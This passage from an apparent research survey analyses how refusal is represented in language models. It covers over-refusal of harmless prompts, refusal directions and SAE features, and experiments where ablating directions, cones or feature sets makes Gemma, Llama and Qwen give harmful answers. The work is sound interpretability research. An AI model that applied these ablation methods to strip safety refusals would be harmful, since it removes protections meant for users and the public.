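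The kind of harmless prompt that gets wrongly refused also varies. In Llama, Canesse and colleagues found that AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as a harmful one, and seldom refused those that shared only its words. In Gemma, CAST had more trouble with harmless prompts that shared words with a harmful one. XSTest's safe prompts rely largely on alarming words, so a developer who tested AlphaSteer on XSTest alone could miss most of its over-refusal.

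## Comparisons across kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline harmless requests. Some are impossible, such as asking a text-only model to transcribe a recording. Others are incomplete, for example because the user forgot to paste in a document. Others are about the model itself, such as questions about its childhood or its hidden instructions.

These requests help distinguish two roles a component might have. If it represents refusal in general, ablating it should stop the model from declining any of them. If it represents harm, or refusal because of harm, the edited model should still decline to transcribe the recording. Tests on harmful requests cannot distinguish these roles, because ablating either kind of component would stop those refusals.

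### Directions from eleven sets of requests

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven prompt sets in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each direction is a difference in means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Seven sets concern restricted content: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, two general safety sets and XSTest. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

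In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The most similar pair was hate speech and crime, at 0.92, and the least similar was incomplete requests and XSTest, at −0.06. Fresh samples of prompts from the same source gave nearly the same direction, with average similarities of at least 0.96, so random variation in the prompts sampled doesn't explain the differences between sets.

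The overlap between sets is harder to interpret, because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless requests. Let a and b be the average activations for two kinds of declined request, and m the average for the harmless ones, all measured from a common centre. If all three have length 1 and are at right angles, the two kinds have nothing in common. Yet the directions computed from them overlap:

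cos(a − m, b − m) = (m·m)/(√2 × √2) = 1/2

A cosine of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of refusal share a component.

Matched prompts with separate controls avoid this problem. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. Each group contains an unsafe request, a request the model cannot answer (often because it concerns something invented), and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. But the unanswerable requests cover topics such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so the models may also have declined some of them for safety reasons.

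Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. This adds no information beyond the cosine c, because the component always equals √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for directions at right angles. Their classifier results are more informative. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also separated unanswerable requests from theirs with 80–86% accuracy. One trained on the unanswerable requests reached only 58–63% on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify the grounds.

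Steering experiments also suggest that different kinds of refusal share a component. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used 64 matched pairs of prompts for each of three kinds of request: ambiguous, unanswerable and harmful. Steering Qwen3-4B along the direction for one kind also changed how often it declined the others. Directions from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from separately collected prompts, which Joad and colleagues used for most of their sets.

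Over-refusal seems to overlap less with other kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues' "over-refusal" set gives another safety direction because, according to their appendix, it contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones. In a separate check, they subtracted the average for harmless requests that the model answered from the average for those it refused. The result had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual harmful-minus-harmless direction, though it also varied more between samples. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that over-refusal directions depend on the task the user sets, while those for harmful requests do not. Ablating the general refusal direction disrupted the safety mechanism more than it reduced over-refusal.

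### Steering with any of the directions

Joad and colleagues steered the models along each direction and measured refusal on the same test set of harmful and harmless requests. The table gives results for six directions in Gemma at four steering strengths. Each cell shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

| Requests used for the direction | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
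|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuard) | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Needing an ability it lacks | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Incomplete | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

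At the highest strength, all eleven directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. At moderate strengths, though, the directions had different effects. At a strength of 60, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmless request, while the direction from incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half.

Weak steering looks highly selective, but the unedited model's refusal rates are uncertain. The researchers built the test set so that the unedited model would refuse half of the requests of each type, and steering it towards refusal should not halve its over-refusal rate. In the corresponding Llama table, the over-refusal rate is 26% even without steering. The unedited models may therefore have answered some requests that they had refused when the researchers chose the test requests.

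Something similar happens in models that take images as well as text. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) steered such models towards declining questions the image could not answer. This increased those refusals under most conditions, but the models also gave generic refusals that did not mention the evidence.

Directions that overlap only partly can still have the same effect when steering is strong. Suppose that r and s are directions of length 1 with cosine c. Adding αr raises the reading along s by αc. If c is 0.5, doubling the strength makes up for the imperfect overlap. Ablation has no such adjustment. Removing r from an activation that lies along s with length t leaves a reading along s of:

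t(1 − c²)

When c is 0.5, three quarters of the reading remains. Even if all eleven directions could turn refusal on, ablating one might leave the others mostly intact.

### Ablating one direction

To test this, Joad and colleagues combined requests from all eleven sets and counted how many refusals each ablation turned into other responses. The table gives these flip rates as percentages.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
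|---|---|---|---|
| One set (lowest and highest of eleven) | 0.0–14.1 | 14.1–39.8 | 0.9–91.8 |
| All eleven sets, average of five draws | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Filtered prompts from all eleven, best of five draws | 81.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 |
| Another selection from WildGuard | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |

Most of the eleven directions from one set flipped few refusals when ablated. In Gemma, ten flipped 3.1% or less, and in Qwen, eight flipped 12.5% or less. The Llama figures are probably too high, because the detailed results cover 256 requests that a smaller Qwen model had refused, while Llama itself refused only 203 requests in the whole pool. Llama must have answered at least 53 of the 256 (21%) before any edit, so a flip rate near 20% could mean that the ablation had no effect.

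The paper's main table reports much higher flip rates (81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen) for a direction built from all eleven sets. According to the appendix, however, the Qwen figure comes from a direction built from WildGuard alone, and the other two come from the best of five draws of filtered prompts. Unfiltered draws from all eleven sets averaged 35.0–45.8%, and in Qwen they ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%.

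Two selections of prompts from WildGuard gave directions that flipped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. This gap is surprising because other samples from WildGuard gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Some other difference between the two selections therefore mattered more than the kinds of refusal they represented, and a mixture of refusal types is not what makes a direction effective.

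The weaker WildGuard direction flipped only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals of restricted content, the kind of refusal it came from. Because the direction barely affects even these refusals, its low flip rates cannot show whether different kinds of refusal depend on different components.

The paper's text reports higher rates than these for refusals unrelated to safety, but they come from a different test, which used 47 requests from each set that Gemma had originally refused. In that test, ablating one safety-derived direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 for the other kinds. The next table shows the share that each model still refused after the ablation.

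| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted content (average of seven sets) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No determinate answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Needing an ability it lacks | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The range of 0.3 to 0.5 fits Gemma but not all the results for Llama and Qwen. Joad and colleagues chose these requests by Gemma's behaviour, so Llama and Qwen may have answered some of them even before the edit.

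The paper does not name the safety-derived direction, but it cannot be the weak WildGuard one. In Gemma, the safety-derived direction stopped 95% of refusals of restricted content, close to the 95.7% that the stronger WildGuard direction flipped in the combined pool. The low flip rates and the near-total loss of safety refusals therefore probably come from different directions.

The safety-derived direction stopped about 58% of Gemma's refusals of the other four kinds, but the stronger WildGuard direction flipped only 25% of them in the combined pool. The two tests used different requests, which may or may not explain the gap.

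The stronger direction is the better test of transfer. In Gemma, it removed nearly all refusals of restricted content but only a quarter of refusals unrelated to safety, so most of the latter did not depend on it. In Qwen, it removed 92.4% of refusals of restricted content and 75.7% of those unrelated to safety, even though it was found from safety prompts alone. Refusal directions seem to be more general in some models than in others.

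### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used SAE features in Gemma to explain why steering along such different directions has similar effects. For each prompt set, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. They call these a shared core, and describe the features found on only one or a few lists as a long tail tied to particular subjects or styles of refusal. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of mostly the same features, and strong steering along any of them activates the core.

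Eleven lists of 1,000 features drawn at random from the 16,384 would have almost no feature common to all of them. But the ranked lists may be too long to isolate refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that about 91 features are active on a typical token in an SAE of the same size at one of these layers. A list of 1,000 must therefore include many features that are rarely active or barely differ between the two groups. The rankings are also more alike because they share the same pool of harmless requests.

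The steering results are better evidence because each set contained only ten features. In Gemma, steering along the average direction of those ten raised refusal of harmful requests from 50% to between 71% and 100%, and over-refusal to between 65% and 100%. Random sets of features had much weaker effects. The same method worked less well in Llama. At the highest strength, ten of the eleven directions made Llama refuse a larger share of harmless requests than of harmful ones.

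The evidence for specialised features rests partly on labels written by GPT-4. It labelled features from the hate speech set as being about harassment, and features from the set about missing abilities as being about drawing or transcribing audio. It labelled one feature as being about harmful public communications when given prompts from all the datasets, but about unsupported media when given only requests for abilities the model lacks. Joad and colleagues conclude that the feature's meaning depends on context. The labels may also reflect the choice of prompts, since GPT-4 was given only the 20 that activated the feature most strongly in each case.

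### Harm and questions about the model itself

Khindkar and Povarova tested by ablation whether two kinds of refusal use different features. They compared harmful requests with requests for Gemma 2 9B to disclose its system prompt or safety rules, which they call self-reference. For each kind, they ranked SAE features by how much more active they were than on ordinary factual questions, then ablated the top 250. A phrase-matching classifier gave these refusal rates:

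| Edit | Harmful requests | Self-reference | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ablate harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Ablate self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Ablating random features had no effect, but the two targeted edits are better controls for each other because both remove 250 features chosen the same way.

Before the edit, a judging model classed 13 of 20 responses to self-reference requests as plain refusals and 7 as deflections. Afterwards, it classed 8 as plain refusals, 10 as deflections and 2 as neither. The edited model still avoided answering 18 of the 20 requests, so the fall in self-reference refusals to 35% mostly reflects a loss of stock phrases. For harmful requests, ablating the harm features reduced plain refusals from 20 to 14 by the same judging model's count, with 1 deflection and 5 responses that were neither. Ablating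 the harm features therefore stopped the model from declining some requests, whereas the self-reference edit mainly changed how it declined.

The researchers computed each direction from 10 prompts per category and tested ablation on 10 to 20, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to rule out a modest side effect. If 11 of 20 responses are refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate is roughly 32% to 77%, well below the original 100%. Even if all 20 are refusals, the true rate could be as low as 83%, or 69% with only 10 prompts. The results support a difference between the two sets of features but cannot show that either edit leaves the other kind of refusal unchanged.

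The features may also track subject matter. Khindkar and Povarova judged only three of the 15 highest-ranked harm features to be directly about harm, and others concerned topics such as biology procedures and programming. Ablating features that respond to dangerous subjects would stop some refusals of harmful requests and leave self-reference refusals intact, even if both kinds of refusal relied on the same later mechanism.

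*experiments on refusal shape in llms*, an informal experiment on Llama 2 7B, found a similar separation. When a direction computed from safety requests was ablated, the model accepted harmful requests but still refused to disclose its internal rules. The post gives no refusal rates for this comparison, so it adds only modest support.

### The wording of refusals

Two edits can change the refusal rate equally and still produce different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful requests that it already refused, and used a judging model to classify the stated reasons for refusal. In Gemma, when they used the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, the stated reason for every refusal was the model's limitations. With the direction from incomplete requests, 76% of responses treated the request as unclear. Safety directions mostly produced objections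 about harm.

The effect was weaker in the other models. In Llama, safety was still the most common reason given for refusing with two of the four directions that came from requests unrelated to safety. In Qwen, 60% of responses steered along the incomplete-request direction were no longer refusals, which is an exception to the idea that every direction pushes a model towards refusing.

Joad and colleagues also tested whether the topics of the prompts caused these differences in wording. They rewrote the requests used to compute a direction, keeping each request's subject but changing the kind of refusal it would prompt, and then recomputed the direction. When they turned safety requests into requests for abilities the model lacks, the number of steered refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety-based refusals from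 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two rewrites had no clear effect. These results show that wording can depend on the kind of refusal, but since only one of the six rewrites had a large effect, they don't show that it usually does.

Khindkar and Povarova measured changes in wording while keeping the decision to refuse nearly constant. They added a harmful-minus-ordinary direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations on ten self-reference requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave frequencies of 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma also began to describe disclosing its instructions as potentially harmful. The counted terms include phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals.

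The reverse edit, adding the self-reference direction on harmful requests, raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe this effect as about ten times smaller than that of the first edit. In their data, the increases were 7.8 for the first edit and 2.5 for the reverse, closer to a threefold difference, and the two word lists are not directly comparable.

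The effect of an edit therefore depends on its form and strength. Strong steering changes whether the model refuses, largely regardless of the request, while weaker steering on a request the model already refuses can change only the wording. Ablation is the best way to change which requests the model refuses, but the result also depends on the layer. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated harm features closer to the output, Gemma complied more often with self-reference requests as well as harmful ones, and some of its remaining refusals changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings about danger.

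## Removing several components in turn or together

When a model still refuses after an ablation, the removed component may be irrelevant to refusal, or something else may have produced the refusal in its place. Telling these explanations apart usually requires removing more than one component.

### Two components, A and B

Suppose two components of a model, A and B, can contribute to refusing a harmful request. Either one alone might be enough for refusal, or refusal might need both. Or A might normally be enough, with B switching on only when A is off.

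| How A and B combine | B in the intact model | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Active | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Refusal needs both | Active | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| B is a backup for A | Inactive | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

If refusal needs two components, removing either one stops it, so testing them one at a time finds both. If either is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, and each looks unimportant until the researcher removes both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to such experiments, describes these two cases and shows that restoring components one at a time has the opposite weakness. When the researcher starts with both components removed and restores one, refusal returns if either is enough, but not if it needs both.

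*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this reasoning to larger networks. It treats them as combinations of AND gates (every input is necessary), OR gates (any input is enough) and ADDER gates (the inputs' contributions add up). Removal can find all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, but not all those to OR gates. Most methods for finding circuits, the groups of connected components that produce a behaviour, rely on removal and so tend to miss redundant routes. The paper also proves that the smallest circuit that best reproduces a behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate. A circuit could therefore reproduce refusal perfectly while omitting another route to it.

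Removing component A, component B or both gives the same results whether B is always active or is a backup that becomes active only when A is removed. To tell which, a researcher has to record B's activity before and after removing A. Anyone who first discards the components that are inactive in the intact model will never test a backup.

A simple calculation shows whether two effects add up:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

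An ablation scores 1 if it ends refusal and 0 if it does not. The interaction between components A and B is the score for removing both minus the scores for removing each alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if either component is enough for refusal or if B is a backup for A, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if refusal needs both.

Averages over many prompts are harder to interpret. Suppose that A alone causes refusal on 50 of 100 prompts and B alone causes it on the other 50. Removing either component ends 50 refusals, and removing both ends all 100. The average interaction is zero, as it would be if the two contributions added up, but results for individual prompts would show that each refusal depends on only one component.

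Researchers can rarely test every combination. A dictionary of 16,384 SAE features contains about 134 million pairs, so they need a way to choose which features to remove together.

### Early reports of self-repair

The first reports of backup components came from tasks other than refusal. In 2022 Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. After they ablated the attention heads that copied the name, other heads, which they called backup heads, did more of the copying.

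In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport a player played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the score of the original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while the contributions of most others barely changed.

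Some late MLPs also responded. In the intact model they lowered the score of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla responded this way even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suggested that dropout teaches models to cope with missing parts.

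Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing two changes:

self-repair = change in output score − change in direct effect

A component's direct effect is what it itself adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common for heads in later layers but usually partial, and its size varied widely from token to token even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's score.

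Rushing and Nanda found two ways a model can partly make up for a removed head without a backup component. One is normalisation. Before a model computes its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the stream's contributions to a score total 10 and the model divides by 5, giving a score of 2. Removing a head that contributed 1 should lower the score to 9/5 = 1.8. But if removing the head also shortens the stream so that the model divides by 4.8, the score is 1.875. Normalisation has then offset more than a third of the expected drop, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough.

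The other cause is that a later component stops counteracting the one removed. Suppose one component raises a score by 1 and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If the first is removed, the later one no longer lowers the score, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though nothing has taken over the missing component's work. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small groups of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts.

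Either mechanism could make a refusal component look less necessary than it is, even though neither gives the model another route to refusal. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a model into states that no input would produce, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the ablation.

### Whether the size of the ablation explains self-repair

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu develop the idea of lost opposition into a general explanation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already opposing it in the intact model. Ablation releases this opposition by an amount that depends on how far it moves the ablated component from its normal value.

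They tested this on matched pairs of true and false statements, such as two sentences that differ only in the fact they assert. For a neuron that helps the model judge the statement, they defined a dose λ, which is +1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 at its value for the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 removes the information about which statement is true. Setting it to 0, as many ablations do, gives a dose of −2, which is well past the value for the false statement, so the ablation would reverse the signal instead of removing it. Marshall and colleagues raised a related problem for refusal directions, where a reading of zero does not necessarily mean "no refusal".

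According to Ahmad and colleagues, a later component's contribution to the verdict, E, depends on the dose along a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the earlier neuron carries no information about the verdict, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component depends on that neuron. If γ is negative, the component contributes more to the original verdict as the neuron's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

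A typical neuron in Qwen 2.5 7B lowers the score margin for the correct verdict by about 2.9 in the intact model. On the fitted line, this effect shrinks to 1.8 when the earlier neurons carry no signal and to 0.6 when they carry the opposite signal. At larger doses, the neuron raises the margin instead. A researcher who tested only a large dose could mistakenly conclude that a previously inactive neuron had begun to support the verdict.

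The experiments covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. The dependence also tended to be stronger where a component's input weights aligned more closely with the earlier neuron's output. This supports the view that the connection exists before any ablation.

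The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task where researchers had first found backup heads. Of the ten heads that the edit could influence, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. Two showed no measurable response. The tenth had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled another head it depended on.

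These tests are evidence against a component that does nothing until the signal disappears and then switches on. They are weaker evidence for a strictly straight line, because the new doses lay between those used for fitting, where any smooth curve could do well, and a slightly curved fit predicted them better. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flattened and the straight-line rule did not hold. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the largest responses they checked. But they replaced one value with another, which need not shorten the residual stream as deletion does, so this result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

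Other evidence suggests that components oppose each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2 has backup heads but showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain every case of self-repair.

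None of these experiments involved refusal, and Ahmad and colleagues measured only a one-word verdict. Under their explanation, a component that opposed a behaviour in the intact model can still support it after a large ablation, even if the change is gradual. Of the 53 components for which they could locate a change of sign, 21 changed sign at or before full reversal. If some refusal components behave this way, removing one could still cause others to start supporting refusal.

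### Inactive features that matter for refusal

Prakash and colleagues looked directly for such interactions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they started with SAE features aligned with a refusal direction and searched for a small set whose ablation made the model give a harmful answer. They succeeded on 70% of the prompts with Llama and 33% with Gemma. Across all prompts, the search returned 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma.

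Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. The search accepted features in groups, so it could have accepted an inactive feature along with an active one. To see whether the inactive features mattered, Prakash and colleagues repeated the ablation without them.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features returned by the search | 110 | 2,538 |
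| Of these, inactive on the prompt | 77 | 1,656 |
| Harmful answers, whole set ablated | about 603 of 861 | about 284 of 861 |
| Harmful answers, inactive features left out | 372 of 861 | 103 of 861 |

Leaving out the inactive features therefore lost about 38% of the successes in Llama and 64% in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features lets the inactive ones switch on and restore refusal, as B does in the backup case. On the other prompts, ablating the active features alone was enough.

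As a control, they also ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. So removing that many active features does not usually end refusal. But the comparison favors the search, which tried many sets on each prompt and kept those that worked. The control also used only active features, so it provides little evidence about the inactive ones. A closer comparison would keep the selected active features and replace the inactive ones with other inactive features from the same layers.

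Prakash and colleagues trained a statistical model of how pairs of features combine and used it to find more features related to the original set. In Llama, ablating only these added features produced harmful answers on 330 of the 372 prompts they checked. Ablating the original active features had also ended refusal on 372 prompts. If these were the same prompts, refusal on most of them needed both groups, so neither group was a backup for the other.

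Activity measurements support this reading. When Prakash and colleagues ablated the added features in Llama, an average of 12% of the active features in the original set switched off, and activity in the rest fell by 81%. The two groups may therefore be parts of one causal chain. In Gemma, ablating the added features alone produced only eight harmful answers and barely affected the original set, whereas ablating the original set switched off all the added features. Gemma's added features thus depended on the original set but were seldom necessary for refusal.

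The feature edits also did more general damage than ablating a refusal direction, at least in Llama. On The Pile, a large collection of varied text, the edits raised Llama's cross-entropy loss from 2.46 to 3.35, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. Ablating the direction left the loss unchanged. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55 with the feature edits. Gibberish did not count as a success, but a heavily disrupted model might activate features that play no role in ordinary refusals.

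### Whether compensation is the only explanation

Zeroing a feature does nothing while the feature is inactive, so an inactive feature can matter in two ways. Ablating other features may switch it on, which would be compensation, or it may already be active elsewhere, at another token of the prompt or while the model writes its reply. Prakash and colleagues call compensation "the only plausible explanation" for the importance of the inactive features, but the second explanation is also possible.

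A feature that promotes refusal phrases could plausibly be inactive throughout the prompt and become active once the model has written "I cannot". If the ablation continues during the reply, removing this feature could change the outcome even if no compensation occurs. The wording feature found in Qwen3-1.7B shows that the first few words sometimes determine whether a reply becomes a refusal.

In the follow-up experiment, Prakash and colleagues ablated only the inactive features and kept the prompts on which this affected the outcome. Ablating features that were inactive at every token of the prompt and reply would have changed nothing, so on the prompts they kept, at least some of these features must have been active somewhere in the otherwise intact model. Compensation could still have happened on those prompts, but it is not the only possible reason that these features mattered.

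The researchers then ablated the active features on those prompts and recorded where the inactive ones became active. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features became active on tokens that the chat format adds, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that begins the text. In Gemma, they became active on a wider range of tokens, most often on the opening marker (16%).

The Llama result is hard to explain as a response to the harmful request. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the opening marker, so its activations cannot contain information about the request. A feature can switch on there only if the ablation changes the marker's activations. Attention can carry that change to later tokens, so it could still affect refusal. But it would not be a backup that is triggered by a harmful request when the usual refusal signal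 is missing.

Patrawala and colleagues studied the same two models and found no correction between neighbouring layers on the opening marker in Llama and only one instance in Gemma. So opposition between neighbouring layers probably does not explain what happened in Llama, although individual features could still oppose one another there.

To test whether the features could cause refusal, Prakash and colleagues strengthened them at the opening marker while the models answered a few harmless requests. Gemma began to describe meditation as harmful and then, with stronger steering, declined to discuss it. Llama mostly produced broken text that repeated the word "no". This is some evidence that the features are enough to cause refusal in Gemma, but very little evidence that they are in Llama. It is also unclear from the automatic descriptions what the features represent, since about 31% of those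 in Llama were described in terms that mentioned punctuation or programming.

Even when compensation is real, it may be gradual. An SAE can make a gradual change look sudden because it sets weak readings to zero. Suppose the encoder's reading for feature B is 2 − 3a, where a is the strength of feature A, and the SAE replaces negative readings with zero. In the intact model a is 1, so the reading is −1 and B appears inactive. Halving A gives B a strength of 0.5, and removing A gives it a strength of 2. B seems to switch on, although the encoder's reading changes linearly with A, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts.

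To separate these explanations, a researcher could record the selected features at every token of the prompt and the intact model's reply. Reducing the active features in steps would show whether the inactive ones respond gradually. Ablating the inactive features only in the prompt, and then only in the reply, would show where they affect refusal. Prakash and colleagues' results show that inactivity on a prompt is a poor reason to leave a feature out of an ablation, but they don't show how often refusal has a true backup.

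### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for multiple components in a different way, by extending their gradient search from single directions to whole regions. They define a cone as the set of all directions

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. The weights λ cannot be negative and cannot all be zero. The search adjusts the b directions until directions sampled throughout the cone pass the tests for a refusal direction. Negative weights would include directions that push against refusal.

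Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They judged each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions generally became less effective. This happened at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models, perhaps because their residual streams have less room for separate directions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

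A model can have infinitely many refusal directions, forming a cone, but only one refusal mechanism. The invented model from earlier refuses whenever x + y exceeds 4, and a harmful request gives x = y = 3. Ablating the direction (1, 0) lowers the sum from 6 to 3, and ablating (0.8, 0.6) gives (−0.36, 0.48), with a sum of 0.12. Ablating any direction with no negative coordinate lowers the sum to 3 or less, which stops the refusal, and adding any such direction can cause refusal. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although the model's refusal depends on a single sum.

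Some evidence from Gemma 2 2B suggests that directions within a cone have different effects. For each prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues compared the best result from several directions with the best of several replies sampled under one direction. Using several directions produced more harmful answers with few attempts, but this advantage disappeared with more attempts, when random variation in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction. Different directions may therefore work better on different prompts, though this could happen with one mechanism or several.

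### Directions that do not affect each other

The directions that define a cone are at right angles to each other, so ablating one leaves the readings along the others unchanged at that point in the network. But it can change those readings in later layers. Suppose an activation has a reading of 4 along v and 1 along a perpendicular direction r, and the next layer adds half of the reading along v to the reading along r. In the intact model, the reading along r rises to 3. If a researcher ablates v before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the reading along r stays at 1.

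Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either one reduced the model's later activation along the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if ablating one does not change how strongly activations align with the other, at any of the layers considered:

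cos(h, r) = cos(h₋ᵥ, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₋ᵣ, v)

Here h is a layer's activation in the intact model, and h₋ᵥ and h₋ᵣ are that layer's activations after v or r, respectively, is ablated throughout the network. The search approximates this by penalising changes in these cosines at the last token of harmful prompts. It does not directly require independence at other tokens or while the model generates its reply.

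Cosines are an imperfect measure of how much of a direction remains, because they also depend on the activation's length. If an activation of length 10 has a reading of 2 along r, its cosine with r is 0.2. If ablating v shortens the activation to 8 but leaves the reading along r at 2, the cosine rises to 0.25. This change in cosine is small when v accounts for little of the activation's length.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this standard relative to the difference-in-means direction and to one another. Ablating each direction alone produced more harmful answers than a random edit, but later directions had weaker effects. Each new direction had to satisfy more constraints, which made the search harder. The models might also have only a few independent directions that affect refusal.

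Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The share of harmful answers rose with each direction added. With four or more, it exceeded the share produced by ablating the difference-in-means direction, although further additions raised it less. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. They take this contrast as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

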